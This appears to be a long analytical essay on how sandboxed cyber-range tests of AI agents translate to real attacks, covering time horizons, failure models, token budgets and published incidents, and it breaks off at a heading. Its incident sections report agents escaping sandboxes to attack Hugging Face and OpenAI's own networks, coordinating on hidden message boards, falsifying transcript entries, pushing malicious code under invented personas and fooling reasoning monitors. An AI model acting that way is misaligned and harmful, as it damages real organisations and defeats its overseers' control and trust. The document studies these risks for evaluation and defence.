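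A realistic rule would also allow for the defender's delay. Testers could record when the first alert occurred and when the agent reached its goal, then calculate the agent's success rate against defenders who take ten minutes, an hour or a day to respond. They could do this with existing records if the range logged its alerts. The result would be approximate, because an agent that lost access to one machine might have found another way to continue.

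If the testers reset everything after stopping a run, the failure has no effect on the next one. To change that, they would have to carry its consequences over, for example by letting the defender keep its repairs and its knowledge of the attacker. The runs would then no longer be independent, and a series of attempts would count as one observation.

Running many series need not be expensive, because series that can end early are short. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success per run, and half of all failures end the operation. A series of up to ten runs would succeed 18% of the time and last 1.8 runs on average. Fifteen such series would take about 27 runs and give an estimate of the series success rate with a standard error of 10 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so model usage for 27 runs at that price would come to about $4,500. Building a defender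 that behaves like a real security team would probably cost far more.

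## Weeks of activity compressed into one session

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in at Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, took 5 hours 18 minutes. Thesis9 points out that some news coverage compared this with the five months AISI had spent building the network, as if the model had done the same work in five hours. Such figures are easy to misread because these tests involve several measures of time and leave out the calendar time a real operation takes.

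### Four measures of time

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Hours a skilled person would spend on the task | About 20 hours for The Last Ones |
| Running time | Hours from the start of a run to its end | 5 hours 18 minutes for the fastest Zero Energy run |
| Token budget | Text the model may process and produce | 100 million tokens per run on AISI's earlier ranges |
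| Calendar time | Days from the first step of a real operation to the last | A month, if a criminal has to wait for the next payday |

Human working time is a measure of difficulty, and an agent may take more or less time than a person would.

The fastest run also understates the typical running time. It cost about $50, but Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about three times the fastest run's time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. All three results work out at roughly $10 an hour, so cost and running time rose together here, but they don't always. If the agent waits an hour for a program to finish, the run gets an hour longer but uses hardly any more tokens.

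AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Its 12 runs lasted at least 124 hours in total, based on their median length and a minimum of 5.3 hours each. Four days have only 96 hours, so some runs must have overlapped. A criminal could also run several agents at once against different companies. If the agents were inside the same company, however, an account lockout or alarm triggered by one would affect the others.

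The token budget limits how much work an agent can do. On two earlier ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An agent may therefore fail only because it runs out of tokens.

### What a single session leaves out

Suppose the payroll criminal's agent needs five hours for its own work but has to stop ten times, for an average of eight hours each time, until an employee logs in or answers a message. The operation takes 85 hours, and an agent that worked twice as fast would save two and a half hours, or 3%. Zero Energy had no real users, and AISI kept internet access off throughout, so the models there never had to wait for an employee.

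Over a longer period, an attacker can also lose access the agent has already gained. If password changes, updates and similar events have a 3% chance of ending that access on any given day, it has a 99% chance of lasting through a five-hour session but only a 53% chance of lasting three weeks. The 3% is invented, and the real chance would be much higher at a company that manages its accounts carefully.

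Waiting can also help the attacker, because new software flaws become public all the time. CyberScoop quotes a report, written by security specialists in response to Claude Mythos Preview, that says the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks is "compressing toward zero". Companies often take weeks to install updates. An agent stuck on Monday may therefore find a new way in on Thursday, which can't happen in a range whose software and internet access stay frozen.

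Memory is also a problem in operations that last several weeks, because the record eventually becomes too long for a model to read at once and the agent has to rely on notes. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open-weight models on programming, web research and document tasks, with and without added memory software. On the long tasks, the memory software didn't improve any model's results and made some worse. This is discouraging for simple memory systems, but each run started from a fresh copy of the files, so the test didn't show how well an agent would resume work after a week away.

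### Finishing before anyone reacts

Some of an agent's speed in the sandbox would carry over to a real attack. If that attack also takes five hours, the company has to respond within that time.

Suppose the first alert goes off when the attack begins. A security team that responds effectively within an hour would stop even the fastest of the Zero Energy runs. If the team takes a day, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would finish before it responds, but no more than half of GPT-6 Astra's. If the attack starts at six on a Friday evening and nobody reads the alert until nine on Monday morning, the agent has 63 hours, and at least half of each model's runs would finish.

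The newer model's speed doesn't affect its score on Zero Energy, but it could decide the outcome against a defender who takes a day to respond. For the same reason, a test without a defender can make a slow agent look more dangerous than it is.

Security specialists call the time between an intrusion and its discovery the dwell time. It varies enormously, as the Stuxnet and Saudi Aramco attacks show. A long dwell time matters less to an agent that needs only one night than to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year. Thesis9 notes that the Zero Energy test provides no evidence about whether a model could keep its access.

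### How testers measure a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed people with relevant experience on tasks that took from a few seconds to eight hours. They then ran 11 models on the tasks and fitted a curve for each one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

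chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the chance of success is 50%, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR found that h, called the 50% horizon, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The result depends heavily on whose working time the testers use. When METR timed people on five real problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

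This may help explain why the first cyber horizons were so short. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of METR's figure for software. But the times for the hardest puzzles came from the first team to solve each one in a competition, and most of the others were AI-assisted estimates based on those times. Slower human competitors would have given the same models a longer horizon. Peters also suggests a reason specific to hacking: one wrong step can ruin an attack with little indication of what went wrong.

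Equal steps on the scale aren't equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

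AISI uses a stricter threshold for its cyber horizons, an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months.

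Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the suite could no longer measure them properly. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth every time after AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

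The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. AISI's figure of 12 hours refers to an expert's work on one of them, with no defender to interrupt it, so it doesn't show that these models can carry out every 12-hour intrusion.

### Messy tasks

METR wanted to know how much its tasks' tidiness mattered, so two contractors and a researcher rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, with one point for each factor present. Five of the factors are directly relevant to resets and failed attempts.

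| Factor | When a task gets the point | Equivalent in the payroll break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Resource limited | Success depends on careful use of something the agent can't easily replenish | Five password guesses |
| Not easily resettable | The agent would find it hard to get back to the starting state, even without an obvious blunder | A locked account |
| Irreversible mistake availability | A fairly weak practitioner has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work | An alert that leads the company to fix the weakness |
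| Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in important ways even if the agent does nothing | New passwords and updates |
| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | An opponent takes advantage of the agent's weaknesses | A security team |

METR's raters used "resettable" more narrowly than most discussions of sandboxes do. They considered whether the agent could return to the start during a run. Testers could still restore everything between runs, even on tasks that got this point.

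The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The payroll break-in would probably score at least 9. It meets the five conditions in the table and four others: it comes from real life, it requires the agent to gather information, it has no automatic scoring, and it makes it hard to tell whether a lost connection was the agent's fault.

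Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. There are several reasons not to extend this trend from a score of 3.2 to 9, which would lower the success rate by 47 percentage points. METR offers the linear fit only as a rough approximation and has no data above a score of 8. The raters also chose factors they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. And because METR added the factors together, the estimate doesn't separate the effect of irreversible mistakes from that of, say, unclear scoring.

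AI agents didn't seem to improve more slowly on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates rose by 40 percentage points on both the tidier and the messier half of tasks of less than an hour. In another experiment, METR gave files meaningless names and told the person or agent less about where to look. People did much worse, but OpenAI's o1 did slightly better on average. Some kinds of mess may therefore be a bigger obstacle to human attackers than to AI agents.

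### If success has a half-life

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The chance of success then halves with each added stretch T, much as a radioactive material decays:

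chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

An agent that completes a task of length T 50% of the time completes one of length 2T 25% of the time and one of length 3T 12.5% of the time. These rates reflect the agent's own mistakes, not the chance that a defender ends the operation after a failure.

The constant-hazard model also predicts the 80% horizon. Solving 2^(−t/T) = 0.8 gives t = 0.32T, about a third of the 50% horizon. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are approximately 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The model predicts 18 minutes at 80%, which is close to METR's 20.

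The two curves differ greatly for longer tasks. The table fits METR's curve to METR's two figures and uses the 55 minutes as the half-life for the other curve.

| Human working time | Constant hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 78% | 80% |
| 55 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours 45 minutes | 12.5% | 18% |
| 9 hours 10 minutes | 0.1% | 4% |

Tests of short tasks can hardly distinguish a curve that predicts 78% success from one that predicts 80%. But at ten half-lives, one of these curves gives a chance of success about 40 times as high as the other, which matters a lot to a criminal who can attack a hundred companies.

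### What the 2026 studies found

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the second hour. This is plausible if the early steps involve understanding the problem and the later ones are routine.

Zhao argues that the data can't support this conclusion, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for a certain agent, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The agent would complete 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour ones. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, a 36% success rate at four hours would imply only 13% at eight. The hazard therefore seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within every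 task. This happens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks by four hours, so nearly all the additional failures at eight hours are among the easy ones.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations by showing whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. But this only works if the start of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same steps. Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking them to carry out either a set number of steps or twice as many. The models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the whole task was longer, and much of the effect came from the longer lists they had to read. A long operation may therefore be harder from the start, and nobody can calculate an agent's chances of completing it just by combining its results on short tasks.

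Errors can also make later errors more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which this happened to models that answered without first reasoning at length, while Qwen3, with reasoning turned on, stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. The type of model may therefore affect whether the hazard rises during a task.

Khanal and colleagues tested how task length affects performance across 396 tasks and 23,392 runs. They divided the tasks into four groups by how long a person takes to do them, from up to five minutes to at least two hours. In software engineering, the average score, which gives credit for partial progress, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so a single half-life can't describe both. While planning the study, they found that human working time is a poor guide to the number of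 steps an agent needs, which is probably one reason for the difference. A person may take hours to read a set of documents that a model can process in a few steps.

They conclude that reliability falls more than proportionally as tasks become more complex, but the nearly flat results for documents show that duration alone doesn't explain this. They also report "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently, in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. Their detector flags a sudden increase in the variety of tools the agent uses within five steps. It could miss an agent that keeps repeating the same action, which they also list as a symptom, and it could mistake a legitimate change of approach for a meltdown.

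### From working hours to calendar weeks

None of this research shows how an agent would perform over several weeks. The constant-hazard model, METR's curve and Khanal and colleagues' groups all measure task length in human working time. METR defines a month of work as 167 hours, because people can't work around the clock. An agent that worked at human speed without stopping would finish in a week. If it had to wait for other people, the same work could take much longer than a month.

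The agent's own mistakes depend mainly on how much work it does, but passwords expire and updates arrive on particular dates. If the two risks are independent, an agent's chance of completing an operation is roughly

2^(−w/T) × (1 − q)^D

where w is the amount of work in human hours, T is the agent's half-life, D is the number of days the operation lasts, and q is the daily chance of losing access for good.

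Suppose the operation involves 20 hours of human work, the agent has a half-life of 40 hours, and q is 3%. The agent's chance of success is 70% if it finishes in five hours, but 37% if it takes three weeks. Doubling the half-life to 80 hours raises the three-week figure only to 44%. Even an agent that never made a mistake would have only a 53% chance, unless it could work faster or regain lost access. So a rapid increase in time horizons could produce a much smaller increase in success at long operations.

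The formula assumes that an agent returning after a week is as capable as one that never stopped. Testers could check this without waiting a week by pausing a run, moving the simulated company's clock forward, applying the updates and password changes due in that period, and restarting the agent with only its saved notes. Several such pauses would add little to the cost of running the model. The testers would still have to decide how often the simulated employees change their passwords, and the agent's score would depend partly on that decision.

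## What failed attempts have cost in real operations

The risks in these calculations, such as a 50% chance that a failure ends the operation, are invented. Since late 2025, companies and government testers have published enough about real attacks by AI agents to check whether failure does as much damage to an operation as such figures assume. Some of the attacks were deliberate, and others came from agents that were supposed to be taking a test.

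A failed attempt costs the attacker more than wasted effort only if it leaves a trace, someone notices the trace, and whoever notices does something that hurts the attacker. A failed login at the payroll company nearly always leaves a line in a log, but the line may go unread, and an employee who reads it may take it for a colleague's typing mistake. So d, the chance that a failure ends the operation, is a product:

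d = chance of a trace × chance that someone notices the trace × chance that the response ends the operation

If these chances are 90%, 20% and 50%, d is 9%, and an agent with a 10% chance of success per run would succeed within ten runs 48% of the time. If every trace ended the operation, that figure would be 11%. StealthBench's judges see everything the agent did, so they provide evidence mainly about the first chance.

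### Attackers who could afford to fail

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group got into about one target in six.

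The failures seem to have done the group little harm. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. In Anthropic's example of one stage, a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work. The report describes no case in which a target noticed a failed attempt and ended the operation.

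Anthropic, which supplied the model, noticed the campaign because the attack had gone on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The bans ended the group's access to Claude through those accounts. But there is evidence that the group had handed its access to some victims' networks to other teams, which may not have needed Claude. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so it can't tell whether the group carried on with another company's.

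This group doesn't resemble the cautious spy agency in the earlier example, which needed a 67% chance of success before an attack was worthwhile. It may have placed a very high value on each intrusion, or expected little harm from getting caught. Knowing that an attacker is a state therefore isn't enough to estimate how much a failed attack would harm it.

Criminals can have even less to lose. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money. With help from at least two commercial AI services, they got into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic in and out of a network) in over 55 countries. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 devices a day, and relied on weak passwords rather than flaws in the firewalls.

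The operator's own notes record repeated failures against anything harder, often because the victim had installed its updates. They describe one victim's key systems as "well-protected". AWS found that the operator, unable to work out why an attack had failed or invent an alternative, moved on to easier targets. The operator lost some time to these failures, but nothing in AWS's account suggests that any of them exposed the campaign.

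Amazon found a server holding the operator's tools during routine threat tracking. The operator had also left attack plans and victims' data there, unencrypted and publicly accessible, so Amazon could see in detail how the campaign worked. Amazon shared the information with partners and says this made the operator less effective, but it doesn't report an arrest or say that the attacks stopped.

### Thousands of failures at Hugging Face

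In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their sandbox while working on ExploitGym, the test of turning known flaws into attacks. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. METR's report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

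Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that most of them failed and "went nowhere", which means at least 8,800 failures. If each failure had independently carried the same risk of ending the operation, a risk of about one in 12,700 would have given the agents an even chance of surviving 8,800 of them. At one in 200, the risk used in the earlier example of 300 actions, they would have had practically no chance.

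These were single actions, many of them probably harmless, so the figure can't replace d for a whole run. But it suggests that an agent can fail in small ways on a real network with almost no consequences.

Some failures even helped other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would be useful to the others. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little budget left. Several volunteers crashed or broke their own runs, but their findings stayed on the message board for the rest. In an ordinary sandboxed test, each of these runs would count as a failure and the reset would erase its findings, so resets can remove an attacker's gains as well as its losses.

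The agents also rehearsed on the live system. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A mistake in one of those commands would not have destroyed anything.

Hugging Face noticed the attack late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first recorded action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off access. Several security systems produced signals in the meantime, but the alerts had too low a priority for anyone to connect them while the attack was spreading. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-assisted monitoring system with eventually linking the signals.

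By then, the agents had long had what they needed to move around. OpenAI calculates in its technical report that they took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Much of this happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

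The response ended the agents' access to Hugging Face but did not stop their activity. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out that none of this raised their scores. Most agents already had the correct flag but wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it.

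### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the board |
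| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal software store that agents had overloaded | OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known weaknesses |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and, on 25 July, all training and use of the main model involved |

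On 27 June, the agents left a trace that people noticed and investigated, but the agents lost nothing. The much stronger response on 5 July wiped out the message board and shut the agents out of the store. But the evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board and found another way onto the internet. Even a forceful response may set an attacker back by only a few days if the attacker can start again.

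Without a reset, later agents could also benefit from what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material from the earlier activity in the software store and used it to regain administrator access.

These warnings are weak evidence of how an outside attacker would fare, because OpenAI was both the agents' operator and one of their victims. It could shut them down completely once it understood what was happening, which no ordinary victim can do. OpenAI also suffered the most serious consequences, as it locked away the model and delayed other training runs. It took these steps because of what the agents had achieved, and their thousands of failures had led to nothing comparable.

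### A refusal and an alarm

Failure had more serious consequences in a test by the UK AI Security Institute in late July 2026, although the first refusal still didn't stop the agent. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber range with seven models, which were deliberately given internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35.

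Nine in 43 is 21%, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. What earlier agents put on GitHub stayed there even though AISI's machines started fresh for each run.

In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project and invented several people to push for its approval. A human maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. The agent lost its chance to get that change accepted, but it then tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

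On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so AISI took up to three days to notice it. As at OpenAI, though, the people who noticed controlled the agent, while the maintainer could only say no to it.

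AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. One refusal is too little evidence to estimate how often maintainers would catch such code. An agent that offered a similar change to many projects would need only one careless reviewer to accept it.

### Traces that stayed unread

Evidence can also exist for months before anyone finds it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tasks. In August, it discovered a fourth, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had held a complete record of the incident for about seven months, but its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access.

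In one of the earlier incidents, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The testers' software gave each run a clean sandbox, but nothing restored the company, where the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If the runs took place one after another, the earlier intrusions didn't lead the company to shut out the later ones, so for that attacker the company behaved much like a target that resets between attempts.

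Another agent, an internal research model, stopped its attack without outside intervention as soon as it identified the systems as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

Someone can also read a trace and not recognise what it shows. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this as true. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour.

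### The cases that nobody reports

Published incidents are a poor sample of real operations because companies can report only what they notice. Suppose 100 criminals use AI agents to break into companies. Half are careless and half are careful, and investigators notice 60% of the careless ones but only 10% of the careful ones. Readers would see 35 reports, 30 of them about careless criminals, and nothing about the other 65 operations. The firewall campaign fits this pattern, since Amazon learned so much about it largely because the operator left the files in the open.

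Undetected successes therefore make failure look more dangerous than it is. Abandoned attempts have the opposite effect. Reports rarely cover attackers who lose an account on the first try and give up, or people who never try because the risk seems too high. The operations large enough to attract attention are mostly those that survived their early failures.

Success rates also can't be calculated without the number of attempts. AWS reports more than 600 compromised firewalls but not how many the operator tried. The success rate would be about 10% if the operator tried 6,000 firewalls and about 0.1% if the operator tried 600,000. For the espionage campaign, Anthropic gives the approximate number of targets but not the number of attempts at each, and the handful of successes it reports includes only those it could confirm.

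Incidents involving test agents are less affected by this problem, because testers usually keep a record of every run, including those in which nothing happened. That is why AISI could report 10 runs out of 122. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic screened about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

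Even these records have gaps. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable. The OpenAI agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests, but they couldn't rule out having missed better falsifications.

Test agents are also an imperfect substitute for criminals, because nobody had told them to attack these organisations or to avoid attention, and they had no money or freedom to lose. Their records are good evidence of how often agents fail and keep going, and of how slowly some organisations react, but they can't show how many human attackers would have given up after the first refusal.

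## What a reset-friendly score can and cannot support

Retries without penalty make a model's failure in a sandbox test more reassuring and its success less alarming. But the score alone is not enough to conclude from a failure that the model is safe to release, or to forecast real attacks from a success, as some people do.

### From failure in the sandbox to safety

The reassuring argument has three premises and a conclusion:

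1. The test was easier than a real attack, because the model could start again after every failure and nobody tried to stop it.
2. The model failed the test.
3. A model that fails at an easier task will also fail at a harder one.
4. So the model would fail in a real attack.

A model that can't get into an account with fifty guesses is unlikely to do it with five. But a sandbox that allows more retries than reality can still be harder in other ways. Testers limit the model's budget, its tools and the number of runs, and a real attacker may be able to exceed all of these limits.

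The evidence that a score can understate capability is strongest for token budgets. On UK AISI's ranges, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per run, and the institute expected a larger budget to raise it further. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a score as "a lower bound, not the ceiling" if performance is still improving when the test stops. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also treats the range results as a lower bound.

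A token limit affects long attacks most. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that token use rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a person about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. If a model fails an attack that would take a person a week, and its limit was 100 million tokens, the limit alone could explain the failure.

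A token limit can even prevent a perfect score. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, at least half of its 12 successes would have counted as failures, unless the model had found a way to use fewer tokens.

Many attackers can afford extra tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Sixteen times as many tokens, or four doublings, would cost about $1,360. If each doubling added five points (an invented figure), the success rate would rise by 20 points.

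Ten free retries may not make up for runs that are too short. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most when models answered questions from knowledge, and least when they worked in an environment that kept the effects of their actions. The comparison covered programming and mathematics rather than hacking, but a network also keeps those effects, so the same may be true of hacking.

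Poor tools and prompts can also cause a failure. IAPS notes that small models from as early as late 2024 have completed some cyber ranges with the help of software that coordinated their work. AISI acknowledges that its agents' simple software and 2.5-million-token limit artificially lower success rates in its time-horizon tests. A model may also refuse to attack, which shows that its safeguards work but not that it lacks the skill. AISI turned off the cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy tests, which removes this problem.

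A reassuring result can quickly go out of date. RAND researchers gave people the leading chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours to solve a set of capture-the-flag tasks. Even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, reports that Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved the whole set for less than $20 in total, taking under an hour on each task. The prompts were simple, and a person was on hand mainly to deal with stuck processes. Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the earlier result partly reflected the limits of chatbots as a tool.

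The premise about easier and harder tasks is also doubtful, because people and models don't always find the same things hard. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of challenges on real products, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard challenges (17%) than on Easy ones (14%). A model can also fail an easier test because of one obstacle that a harder target lacks. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, got stuck in the office network on Cooling Tower.

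The argument is strongest when performance has stopped improving with extra tokens, several sets of tools and prompts have failed, and the task isolates a step that every attack in the threat model requires. AISI is trying to identify "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the model tested. The Decoder reports that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, so criminals may soon be able to download a more capable model.

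### What a handful of runs can show

Luck also affects the score, because testers often run a range only ten times. A 95% exact interval contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a result this low or lower would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result this high or higher would have a 2.5% chance.

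After ten failures in ten runs, the upper limit is the value of p for which

(1 − p)^10 = 0.025

This gives 31%. After 12 successes in 12 runs, solving p^12 = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 74%. The 78% mentioned earlier for the same result is a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end.

| Result | Example | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Models other than Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower | 0% to 31% |
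| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April 2026 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | A newer version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 74% to 100% |

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence against a small risk. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all ten runs 90% of the time, yet a criminal who used it against 1,000 similar companies would get into about ten of them. Testers would need 72 consecutive failures to bring the upper limit down to 5%, and 368 to bring it down to 1%. At $85 per run, the two sets of runs would cost about $6,100 and $31,300. A government institute could afford this for a few important tasks, but probably not for every task and model.

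These intervals account only for chance variation between runs on the same range. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked one simulated network 12 times, so its results are weak evidence of how its success rate would vary across 12 different companies. More runs on Zero Energy would narrow the interval but would not measure that variation.

### From success in the sandbox to harm

The alarming argument starts from a success:

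1. The model succeeded in the sandbox.
2. The sandbox resembled a real target in everything that affects the outcome.
3. Attackers will be able to use the model as the testers did.
4. So the model would succeed in a real attack.

The claim of resemblance is the weakest premise, mainly because of detection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) studied the attack software that criminals now combine with AI models, and found that these systems work fast, search exhaustively and learn from their failures, but are noisy and therefore easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter.

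How much an attacker's noise matters depends on how well the defenders detect it. In CISA's two exercises, the red teams used the same methods at both organisations. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team took the affected machines offline within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other organisation, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and the attackers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them. The same sandbox score would be a poor forecast for the first organisation and a much better one for the second.

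Lasting effects and elapsed time also weaken the forecast, since a real company could change a password after a blocked action or install an update before the agent finishes. Updates weaken it less for neglected systems. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations with industrial equipment in which only 15% installed updates at least monthly.

Access to the model is another condition. AISI points out that its Zero Energy results don't reflect how the two Astra models perform with the safeguards that apply to public users. A criminal would have to get around those safeguards, steal the model or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability.

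For these reasons, a success supports a narrower claim than the argument's conclusion. UK AISI, for example, limited its conclusion from The Last Ones to small, weakly defended networks. After Zero Energy, NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Neither conclusion requires a forecast of how often real attacks would work.

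### One success among many targets

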